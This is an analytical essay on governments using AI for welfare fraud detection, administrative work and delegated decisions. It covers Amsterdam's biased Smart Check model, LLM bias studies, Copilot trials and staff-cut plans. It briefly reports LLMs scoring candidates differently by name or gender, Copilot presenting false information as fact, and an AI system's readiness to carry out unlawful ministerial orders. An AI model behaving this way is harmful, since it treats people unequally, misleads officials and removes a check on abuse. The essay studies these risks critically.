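By the city's chosen measure, the first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city tried to fix this by changing how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation and more weight to those that hadn't. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

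This worked on the test data. The false positive share became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and accuracy was 20 percent higher than caseworkers' in the city's tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. So did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems support when it treats this as mathematically inevitable. The theorems show that an imperfect model can't close every gap at once when the groups' underlying rates differ. A model with better information could still narrow several gaps together, but reweighting gave Smart Check no new information.

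In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

The model probably flagged too many people because the city had set the threshold too low, and the city could have raised it. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers usually flagged only about 7 percent of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 112 of 800 men and 137 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one pilot in twelve.

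The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that continuing would have been very difficult to justify after it had shown bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

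Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot that equal results for migrants overall wouldn't guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular district. He was right that the groups multiply quickly, and with 1,600 applications they soon become too small for a city to tell bias from chance.

### Changing only the name

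An LLM that reads letters and case notes may respond to a name even if no one told it to. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same document many times and changing only the name or another sign of group membership. If the average result changes, that detail must have caused it.

For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had LLMs score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

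Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger effects in the opposite direction for race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percent, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably prevent these gaps, and reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Altering the models' internal signals for race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percent, but a government can do this only if it has access to the model's internals.

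Both studies concern hiring. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (Rickman, 2025) came closer to testing a benefits decision. It used real case notes on 617 people receiving care from a London council. Rickman changed the person's gender in the notes, had models summarise both versions, and compared almost 30,000 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and in stronger terms than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might give a woman less help than a man with the same needs, though the study didn't measure how much care anyone received.

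Even the direction of the bias varies, so an agency can't safely rely on another agency's result. It would have to test its own model on the kind of files it handles, and repeat the test after each update. A model that passed could still treat people unequally in other ways. The IRS's software, for example, would have passed easily because it didn't use taxpayers' names or race.

### Prejudice among officials

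In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2019) ran almost the same test on public officials, e-mailing simple questions to more than 19,000 US offices, including libraries, school districts and sheriffs. About 72 percent replied when the sender's name sounded white. When the name sounded Black, the reply rate was almost 4 percentage points lower and the replies were less likely to be cordial.

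German welfare offices discriminated less visibly. For *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017), Hemker and Rink sent questions about benefits to all of the offices. The offices replied to people with German and foreign names at about the same rate, but gave lower-quality answers to those with foreign names. An auditor who counted only replies would have missed this difference, which might have led some claimants to give up on benefits they were entitled to.

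These experiments measure how offices answer questions, which is easier to test than how they decide claims. Evidence on decisions is rarer, but Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias as a benchmark for Smart Check. According to the Pulitzer Center, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities.

The figures undermine any comparison that treats officials as neutral, but they don't show whether officials or machines are more prejudiced. A 4-point gap in replies to e-mails can't be compared directly with a 3-point gap in hiring, and neither shows who would wrongly lose a pension.

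### Is a machine's bias easier to fix?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the 2016 impossibility paper, made the case for machines in a 2019 newspaper article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. His main example was software that chose US patients for extra medical help by predicting how much their care would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues calculated in 2019 that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Changing what the software predicted removed much of the bias.

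Prejudice is easier to measure in an LLM than in a clerk. A researcher needs roughly 4,000 e-mails for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one in US offices, 72 percent against 68. No one could send a single clerk that many without the clerk noticing. A tester can run 4,000 altered files through an LLM in an afternoon, then change the instructions and run them again.

Testing an AI system for prejudice depends on access to it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. The Dutch tax authority kept its childcare model hidden from the public for years.

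Testers also need to know which group each person belongs to and what the right decision would have been in each case. Governments often have good reasons not to collect data on group membership. The IRS has to guess taxpayers' race from their names and addresses, and a European city would face strict data protection rules for recording ethnicity. Agencies also usually don't know what the right decision would have been for people they didn't investigate. The IRS does have this information because it audits about 14,000 taxpayers a year at random, which is costly and burdens many honest people. Without those audits, Elzayn and colleagues could have measured the racial gap but could not have traced it to the choice of target.

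Fixing bias is harder than measuring it. Amsterdam found its model's bias before the model affected anyone and corrected it on old data, but then saw a different bias in new cases. The hospital software was easier to fix because its target was clearly wrong and records of patients' illnesses offered a better one. For welfare fraud, the only available target may be earlier investigators' judgments.

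In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). An office that stops using a model still has to choose whom to check. A lottery would select every group at about the same rate, but if only 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, 97 of every 100 people investigated would have committed no fraud. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

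## Replacing administrative work and counting the savings

Officials who handle claims and contracts also spend time writing letters, taking minutes and looking for documents. Governments hope AI will do enough of this work to let them employ fewer people. To find out whether it does, they have to count separately the time staff save, the posts they eliminate and the money they no longer spend.

### Time, posts and money

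Suppose an office employs 100 people who cost £50,000 a year each (an invented figure), and an AI assistant saves each of them 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Together they save the working time of almost six people. But each person saves only a few minutes at a time, on tasks such as writing an email or a record of a meeting, so nobody's job becomes unnecessary. To save money, the office has to rearrange the work so that 94 people can do it, and then not replace the next six who leave. That would save £300,000 a year before costs. If it keeps all 100, the public may benefit from faster or more careful replies, but the budget stays the same.

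A minister can also cut posts even if the software saves no staff time. Abolishing six posts lowers the wage bill by £300,000 regardless of how much work the software takes over, but if it takes over little, claimants wait longer.

Spending can fall even when the number of posts rises. The Dutch government wants to move some contractors onto its own payroll, which adds posts but costs less, according to Rijksoverheid (2025), the central government's website. A department could also cut posts and spend more, if it dismisses clerks and then hires consultants to run the software that replaced them.

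### Two evaluations of the same assistant

From the end of September to the end of December 2024, 12 British government bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds an LLM into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days over a full year. Seventeen percent noticed no clear saving, and 82 percent didn't want to go back to working without it.

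Towards the end of the trial, users estimated their daily time saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group for the time savings. People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

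The 26-minute average also comes from the 7,115 people who answered the survey, who were keener users than other licence holders. Only 2 percent of them had never used Copilot, while about 20 percent of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive people saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the users in the survey, the average per licence falls to about 21 minutes. If only the people who answered saved any time, it falls to about 9 minutes.

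The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and ran its own, more careful evaluation. It gave about 70 percent of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week in November, it asked them to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analyses the 300 usable diaries, 82 percent of them from volunteers.

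If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. The larger survey ignored both cases, and correcting for them changed some of the results a lot.

| Task | Hours saved per use, as first reported | Hours saved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
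| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department also watched a few people do set tasks with and without Copilot, and an analyst who didn't know who had used it marked the results. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. In Excel they were slower and made more mistakes. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those without Copilot, so redoing the slides could take up the time saved. Only 11 people took part across the four tasks, so differences in skill could explain much of the variation in results.

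The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. The department consulted six colleagues without Copilot, and they hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. But measuring productivity wasn't a key aim, and the department collected little data on it, so the result is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

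The two evaluations roughly agree about how much time was saved. Multiplying the department's corrected savings for each task by the number of times people recorded it gives about two hours a week for each diary, or 25 minutes a working day. The evaluations differ because the department also asked what happened to the time saved. Its assessment of value for money was still under way, so neither evaluation shows whether the licences paid for themselves.

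France has since tested an AI assistant for ten months. It cut writing time by about 12 percent and time spent summarising documents by 16 percent, according to *Can AI replace government jobs?*, a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times. These percentages apply only to those tasks, so an official who spends a quarter of the week writing would save about 3 percent of the week. The French government is giving the assistant to all public sector workers but says it won't accept AI that replaces civil servants, so it presumably doesn't expect to save on their salaries.

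Copilot has changed since 2024, and current models are much stronger, so a new trial might well find larger savings. It would need to measure how many cases an office completes, how many it gets right and what it spends.

### Where the forecasts come from

Horton (2025) reported in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the UK government wants productivity savings of £45 billion a year across the public sector, with AI at the centre of the plan. The figure comes from the government's *State of Digital Government Review* of January 2025, which estimated what full digitisation could save. It includes gains from moving services online and reducing fraud, so it isn't a forecast for AI assistants alone.

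The trial's result gives a rough indication of how much assistants might contribute. The UK has about 6 million public employees, so £45 billion is £7,500 for each of them. If all of them, including nurses and prison officers, saved 13 days a year, each day would have to be worth £577 to reach that total. At the invented office's rates, a working day costs about £230, so 13 days for everyone would be worth roughly £18 billion. The government would save that sum only if it cut its wage bill for every minute saved.

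In July 2024, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank set up by the former prime minister, estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 percent of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Its researchers took thousands of task descriptions from a US database of occupations and used GPT-4 to judge which tasks AI could help with.

Critics objected to using GPT-4 to rate which tasks AI can do. GPT-4 has no experience of working in a benefits office, and if it generally overrates AI, rating more tasks won't cancel the error. The best defence of the method is that human experts would need a very long time to rate so many tasks, and they would be guessing too. A fair test would compare GPT-4's ratings with timed work on a sample of the tasks.

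Even when AI can help with some of a post's tasks, the government is still a long way from being able to abolish it. A fifth of a working day is 90 minutes, more than three times the saving users reported in the British trial. The institute argued that the government could determine how quickly the gains arrived. This is partly true, since ministers can buy software and redesign services, but they can't decide how accurately the software reads a medical report.

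The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimated that AI could support 40 percent of public sector activities, according to Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year*. This matches the Blair institute's figure but adds little support to its forecast, because AI can support an activity without saving much time on it. Spell-checking, for example, supports almost all writing but saves only a little of the time spent on it.

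### The Dutch plan

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced cuts of €900 million to its central administration in 2027, rising to €3.5 billion a year from 2035. It estimated that the cuts would eliminate 25,000 full-time posts, roughly 15 percent of the total. Police and defence are exempt, so the cuts elsewhere are heavier. A letter to parliament mentions reductions of 45 or even 60 percent in some departments, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul*.

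€3.5 billion divided by 25,000 posts is €140,000 a year per post, which is a lot for an average official. If a post cost €100,000 including pension and other employer's costs (an assumed figure), removing 25,000 would save €2.5 billion, and the other €1 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

The government's announcement, *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), describes several possible sources of savings, including plainer facilities in ministries, standardised computer systems, joint purchasing and the sale of surplus buildings, with one desk for every two employees. The government also wants far fewer permanent advisory councils (now 28), advisory committees (about 150) and policy evaluations (400 a year). It plans to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year and to decide which tasks to stop doing. The announcement doesn't divide the €3.5 billion among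 these measures.

The government won't present its goals and savings plans for AI until the first quarter of 2027, although newspapers called the plan AI-led. It therefore chose the total before publishing any estimate of AI's contribution. If the government stops inspecting something and the inspectors leave, it saves money, but that isn't evidence that software can do their job.

In EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?*, Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, objected to starting with a sum of money. He would first ask which staff each department had added in the past six years, why, and what they had achieved. He also pointed to shortages in prisons, court support and public works. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge, said digital systems could do some work with fewer people, such as checking tax returns. Van der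 Meer thought Van der Burg was overestimating AI, because officials often have to deal directly with citizens and businesses.

Past targets give some reason for doubt, because central government staff grew by 41 percent between 2018 and 2025 even though earlier governments had promised cuts. *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (2025), from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, discusses a target that was to reach €1 billion a year in 2029. A later government added another, rising to €1.4 billion a year from 2030, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publications site. If the €3.5 billion includes these older targets, AI needs to account for even less of it.

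Staff numbers still grew in 2025, but much more slowly, rising 1.9 percent to 160,016 full-time posts. Rijksoverheid (2026) also reports that contractors' share of staff spending fell from 15.4 to 13.1 percent. Some of the new officials may be former contractors, so the government could be saving money even while moving away from its target for posts. The number of IT staff grew by 5.5 percent. A government that replaces clerks with software will probably need more IT staff. IT is also where the government relies most on contractors, who accounted for 43 percent of the cost of IT work between 2018 and 2023.

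### New Zealand's missing costs

In May 2026, RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, reported that the government plans to cut 8,700 public sector jobs in about 40 core agencies and make more use of AI. The government expects to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years, or about NZ$276,000 per job. Whether that looks cautious or ambitious depends on how quickly the jobs are cut. If they were all cut on the first day, the saving would have to be about NZ$69,000 per job per year. If they were cut evenly over the four years, each would be gone for an average of two years, and the saving would have to be about NZ$138,000 per job per year.

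In parliament, the opposition asked what the AI would cost to license and introduce. Paul Goldsmith, the minister for digitising government, said he didn't have an exact figure. He explained that agencies had many different arrangements and that the government was replacing them with a more centrally guided system. That might well lower prices, since one large buyer can bargain better than 40 small ones. Without the AI's cost, nobody can tell whether the NZ$2.4 billion is the net saving or only the amount saved on salaries.

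Alexandra Andhov, chair in law and technology at the University of Auckland, said the published plans didn't really show the cost of AI. She listed licence fees, model upgrades, audit and oversight as continuing expenses, and argued that AI companies are now charging below cost to win customers. If she is right, a saving based on this year's prices could shrink when the contract is renewed. Prices could also fall as models become cheaper to run, so a government should calculate its savings for both rising and falling prices.

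### Costs to subtract

A saving can disappear quickly, as it does in the invented office, which has cut six posts and bought an AI assistant for its remaining staff. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Item | Effect on the yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Six fewer salaries | £300,000 saved |
| Licences | £25,000 spent |
| Training, security and audit | £40,000 spent |
| Correcting mistakes and handling appeals | £60,000 spent |
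| Three extra staff for additional letters and complaints | £150,000 spent |
| Net saving | £25,000 |

Licences are among the smallest costs of using AI for administrative work and the easiest to find in the accounts. The time staff spend checking work is harder to find because it is part of the ordinary wage bill. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people using Copilot spent less time checking emails in about half of cases, but more time checking slides in 30 percent of cases. Twenty-two percent of respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and others may have missed such errors.

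Mistakes that reach the public can cost far more than checking for them would have. Australia's Robodebt scheme cost more than twice what it saved, even before the latest compensation.

The extra letters in the table are there because AI also makes it cheaper to write to the government. A tenant who once gave up on a complaint can now have a chatbot draft three pages of legal argument in a minute. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues documented 84 cases of what they call "agentic flooding" in 11 countries, according to The Straits Times. These are AI-assisted surges in complaints, court claims and other requests. A collection of cases doesn't show how much total work has grown, but a simple formula shows how much growth an office can absorb. If AI cuts the time per case by a share s and the number of cases grows by a share g, the office needs

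(1 − s) × (1 + g)

times as many staff as before. With a saving of 26 minutes a day, a rise of about 6 percent in the number of cases uses up the whole gain. If AI saved a fifth of the time, as the Tony Blair Institute forecast, the number could grow by 25 percent.

Some of the new complaints will be justified. A person with poor written English can now explain why a decision was wrong. Handling that complaint takes the office time but improves the result. Charging a fee for each complaint would quickly reduce the number, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that it could shut out people with genuine claims.

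Cutting posts can also remove knowledge that the office needs later. Experienced officials know which forms people misunderstand and which old rule still applies to a pension from the 1980s. New officials often learn this by handling routine cases, so if software takes over that work, in ten years the office may have nobody able to judge the difficult cases.

Losing staff also weakens the government's bargaining position with its supplier. Suppose a system costs £200,000 a year and replaces 20 people who cost £1 million. The office can refuse a price increase while those people still work there. Once they have left, it would have to recruit and train replacements before it could stop using the system, so the supplier could charge several times the original price and still cost less than rehiring staff. A rival supplier would limit how far the price could rise, provided the office can move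 its records and instructions without rebuilding everything.

For most countries, the supplier is also foreign. Goldsmith said he knew of no New Zealand provider on the scale of Claude or Copilot. The Dutch government wants to use Dutch and European suppliers as far as possible. This could make it less dependent on American companies but may leave it with weaker models, since few of the leading ones come from Europe.

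### What an agent can do unattended

An AI agent that handled whole case files could eliminate jobs more directly than an assistant that saves staff small amounts of time. Whether the agent can work unsupervised depends on how long the task is and how often mistakes are acceptable.

By METR's lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours. A benefits office couldn't send out decisions if half of them were wrong.

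Shorter tasks are more reliable. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of t hours correctly is

0.5^(t/11.3)

Both the assumption and the 11.3 hours are only rough guides.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in a skilled person's time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |
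| 99.9% | about 1 minute |

For earlier models, METR's estimates at 80 percent were shorter than this formula gives, so the lower rows may be optimistic. Government files also differ from software tasks. They have documents missing and statements that contradict each other, and an agent can't run a test to see whether a disability assessment is correct. But many office tasks are easier than the programming tasks METR uses.

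On these figures, an agent could plausibly be left to sort incoming post, copy details into a register or look up a payment date, if somebody checks a sample of the results and mistakes are easy to reverse. It shouldn't be left to decide disability claims that take two hours each, because at 90 percent reliability it would get 10,000 of every 100,000 wrong.

A person can check the agent's work instead, and an unreliable agent may then still save time. If a case takes T minutes by hand, checking takes c minutes, and the agent fails in a share f of cases that a person then has to redo, the average case takes a person

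c + fT

minutes. Take a case of 60 minutes and an agent that fails one time in five. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average falls to 27 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62, and the office would do better without the agent.

Programmers can often check code quickly by running it, which partly explains why AI has spread so fast in software. But checking a decision to refuse benefits may mean rereading the whole file. It takes longer if the agent can't cite the document it relied on, a problem that users in the British trial had with Copilot's agents in 2024. The formula also assumes that the checker finds every mistake, which is least likely in an office that has already let its experienced staff go.

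## Choosing which powers may be handed over

A government could have good reason not to let an AI system refuse people benefits, even if the system did so as accurately as officials and at half the cost. Officials who can tax people or stop their income also have duties, such as explaining their decisions and answering for them. Good performance doesn't show whether an AI system can meet those duties, or whether a person can meet them on its behalf.

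### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation compares machines with the officials they would replace. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the US lawyers Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, arguably one that is more complex and more open to abuse. Officials forget things, get tired and have prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink. Coglianese and Lai conclude that a government should ask which kind of algorithm works better for a given task, since neither is perfect.

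One drawback of relying on people is delay. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of the same two lawyers' argument, mentions that the US tax authority had a backlog of up to 35 million returns in early 2022. The agency planned to hire as many as 10,000 people to clear it.

Software can also be more accurate than people. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, cites the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects injury reports from 200,000 businesses and codes each report by occupation, type of injury and cause. Its AI system assigned 81 percent of the codes and was more accurate, on average, than a trained person. Coglianese adds that a single system should treat similar cases more consistently than many officials would. An auditor can test the system for bias by feeding it data and checking the results.

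This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect software. But Coglianese wrote in 2020 about predictive models, which usually give the same output for the same input. LLMs often don't, as DeepSeek's varying budgets for Spain showed. The comparison also covers only how well a task is done, while most objections to delegation are about who has the right to do it.

### Consent to taxes and spending

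In a democracy, people who dislike their taxes can vote for someone who promises to change them. If a machine set taxes and divided the money, it would impose priorities that no voter had chosen.

Coglianese replies that US law already lets Congress delegate rule-making, as long as Congress provides some guiding principle. The Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Machine-learning software can't work from a phrase like that because it needs a mathematical objective, so Congress would have to give clearer guidance than it gives many agencies now. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* similarly suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are.

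LLMs weaken this reply, because they accept vague instructions and fill the gaps themselves. Nothing then forces the legislature to be precise.

Still, legislatures already use formulas to set some spending. Many countries raise pensions each year in line with prices or wages, without a new vote. Legislators can foresee roughly what such a formula will do, and they can repeal it. The need for consent therefore allows an AI system to apply priorities the legislature has approved, but not to choose the priorities itself.

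### Reasons a person can contest

Officials usually have to explain a decision to the person it affects. This is difficult when they rely on a predictive model that combines hundreds of details in ways even its makers can't explain.

Coglianese thinks a general explanation would usually satisfy US courts. The agency would describe what the model was designed to do and show that tests had confirmed it worked. He compares this with fining a food company for storing food at too high a temperature. The inspector has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't need to understand how it works.

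The comparison works for facts that someone can measure again. A company that doubts the thermometer can bring its own, but a claimant has no second instrument to measure how disabled she is. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher also rejects general explanations, arguing that a government that respects people as equals must let them examine the factors behind a decision, not just tell them that the system tends to get good results.

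People often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and an LLM can do the same more fluently. An agency can avoid relying on such explanations by stating the facts it found and the rule it applied, for example that a claimant had savings of £17,000 and the limit is £16,000. The claimant can then check the figure against her bank statement, whether a person or a machine made the decision. If an agency can't state a decision this way, the claimant has nothing definite to contest, and a machine shouldn't make that decision alone.

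### Seeing the unusual case

Rules can't cover every case, so officials who deal with the public have to interpret them. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy. For instance, a caseworker who notices that a claimant can't read the form may help him fill it in instead of rejecting the claim.

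The same freedom lets officials be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the Dutch student grants office before it had computers. Officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. But they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

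The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, and it had to standardise more of each assessment as computers took over more of the work. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which software designers and system analysts are the key people. These designers have discretion of their own. If one of them decides that a couple count as separated after 30 days apart, that choice affects every couple in the country, though the designer never meets any of them.

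Supporters of automation can reply that getting rid of the sewing rule is worth losing some telephone calls, and that officials could still handle unusual cases. But someone has to notice that a case is unusual, and Arkansas's home-care software failed to do this for people with cerebral palsy. An LLM might do better because it can read a letter containing details that don't fit any box on the form. However, it can't take account of facts nobody has written down, and many people in trouble don't know which facts would help them.

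### Someone to hold responsible

Voters can remove a minister, and a court can punish an official who takes bribes, but neither can do anything comparable to a machine. In Albania, the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for a contract awarded by Diella.

Coglianese answers that the law should treat algorithms as machines and hold the officials who commission and oversee them accountable. The judge in the humanities grants case took a similar view when she refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

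Danaher gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. He uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure how people take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He compares this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is space. The workers know why it does so, but they can't find anything without it. If a ministry depended on software in this way, its minister could take the blame for a decision but might be unable to explain or correct it.

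Danaher accepts that such systems may produce better results, and possibly less bias. He argues that these benefits have to be weighed against the loss of participation and understanding, but he doesn't conclude that governments should reject the systems. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes part of his argument, holding that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense.

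If that is right, the duties remain with the people who install the system. Nobody can personally vouch for two million decisions a year, but one named official can reasonably answer for the error rate and for how quickly the agency acts on warnings. That official needs the power to switch the system off. This wouldn't guarantee accountability. After Robodebt, officials escaped prosecution even though an inquiry found that they had misled others.

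### One system in place of many officials

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. A new president can sign an order, but it often has little effect until public servants change what they do. Their numbers and long careers make sudden change difficult. If AI systems replaced most of them, whoever controlled the systems could change what the government does at once. A single change to a prompt could make a welfare programme favour one group, or turn a regulator's attention away from a particular company.

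Suppose a minister wants 2,000 caseworkers to reject valid claims from a district that voted for the opposition. The order has to reach all of them, and any one of them could refuse it or show it to a journalist. With an AI system, the minister might need only one person with permission to edit its instructions. Judging by the dice experiment, the system would also be less likely than a caseworker to refuse.

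The same control could help an elected government carry out its mandate. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could let new leaders put voters' wishes into effect quickly. A party that wins an election by promising faster disability payments may find that unelected officials are slow to change their habits. From this point of view, their slowness protects old policies whether or not voters still want them.

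But a mandate doesn't entitle a government to break the law. The legislature is elected too, and its laws remain in force until it changes them. Schneier and Sanders warn that a president who commanded AI agents directly could more easily get around what Congress intended. Resistance from officials is most valuable when an order is unlawful and least defensible when it is lawful. An AI system could in principle carry out lawful changes quickly and block unlawful ones, but someone would need the power to enforce that limit on the minister.

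Coglianese doesn't think the risk of abuse should stop responsible governments from using algorithms. He points out that better medicine also makes an oppressive country's army healthier, and nobody opposes medicine for that reason. The analogy doesn't account for elections, through which a responsible government that builds a central system will eventually hand it to a successor that may not be responsible. Coglianese also argues that bias is easier to fix in an algorithm, because retraining one algorithm is easier than retraining two million US government employees. This increases the danger, since it is equally true for someone who wants to introduce a bias.

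In a later essay, Schneier and Sanders argue that the main problem with DOGE's use of AI was the aims of the people behind it. They want leaders who represent the public, more openness about how agencies use AI, and independent inspectors. Electing better leaders helps only while they stay in office, so any system a government designs should also be safe under its successors.

### What the public accepts

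Surveys differ widely on how much power people would give to AI. In January 2019, Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

A recent American poll found even more support among younger voters. The polling company Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that 41 percent would support it if AI continued to improve. Heartland's Donald Kendal linked this support to young voters' belief that the current system is failing them.

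Far fewer people would let AI make decisions about individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026 about using AI to choose whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. More people would accept it as an assistant (34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole).

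The two American results aren't directly comparable. The Heartland poll covered only younger voters and asked about a future, improved AI as an alternative to politicians, whom many people dislike. The Rutgers survey covered adults of all ages and asked about specific decisions that could affect them. People may well support rule by AI in general and still want a person to make decisions about them individually, such as whether to grant them parole.

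Support also depends on what people expect AI to achieve. In 2025 the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes by using AI. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 42 percent were confident that it would reduce costs, but only 35 percent that it would treat people fairly and 32 percent that it would protect personal information. Another figure in the survey was that 35 percent weren't confident about any of the six.

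The OECD found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This can be reconciled with Kendal's explanation, in which distrust increases support for AI. Someone who distrusts politicians might want a machine to replace them and still oppose one that politicians control, which is the kind governments are generally offering.

Party loyalty may also matter. Rutgers reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of people confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that time, so people may be judging whoever they think controls the technology, though the survey didn't test this.

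Experimental evidence is more limited. In the Google DeepMind exercise on dividing an imaginary budget, people were less satisfied when a single model decided than when they or an agent argued their case. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar preference from surveys in Britain and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed letting it make democratic decisions.

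### Four questions about each power

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which powers a government may hand over. US courts judge whether a procedure is fair by weighing the person's interests, the risk of error, and the cost to the government. Coglianese says this test would nearly always favour a machine that was cheaper and made fewer mistakes. He recommends a longer checklist that includes whether the goal is precise, whether there is enough data, how the change would affect people, and how much is at stake.

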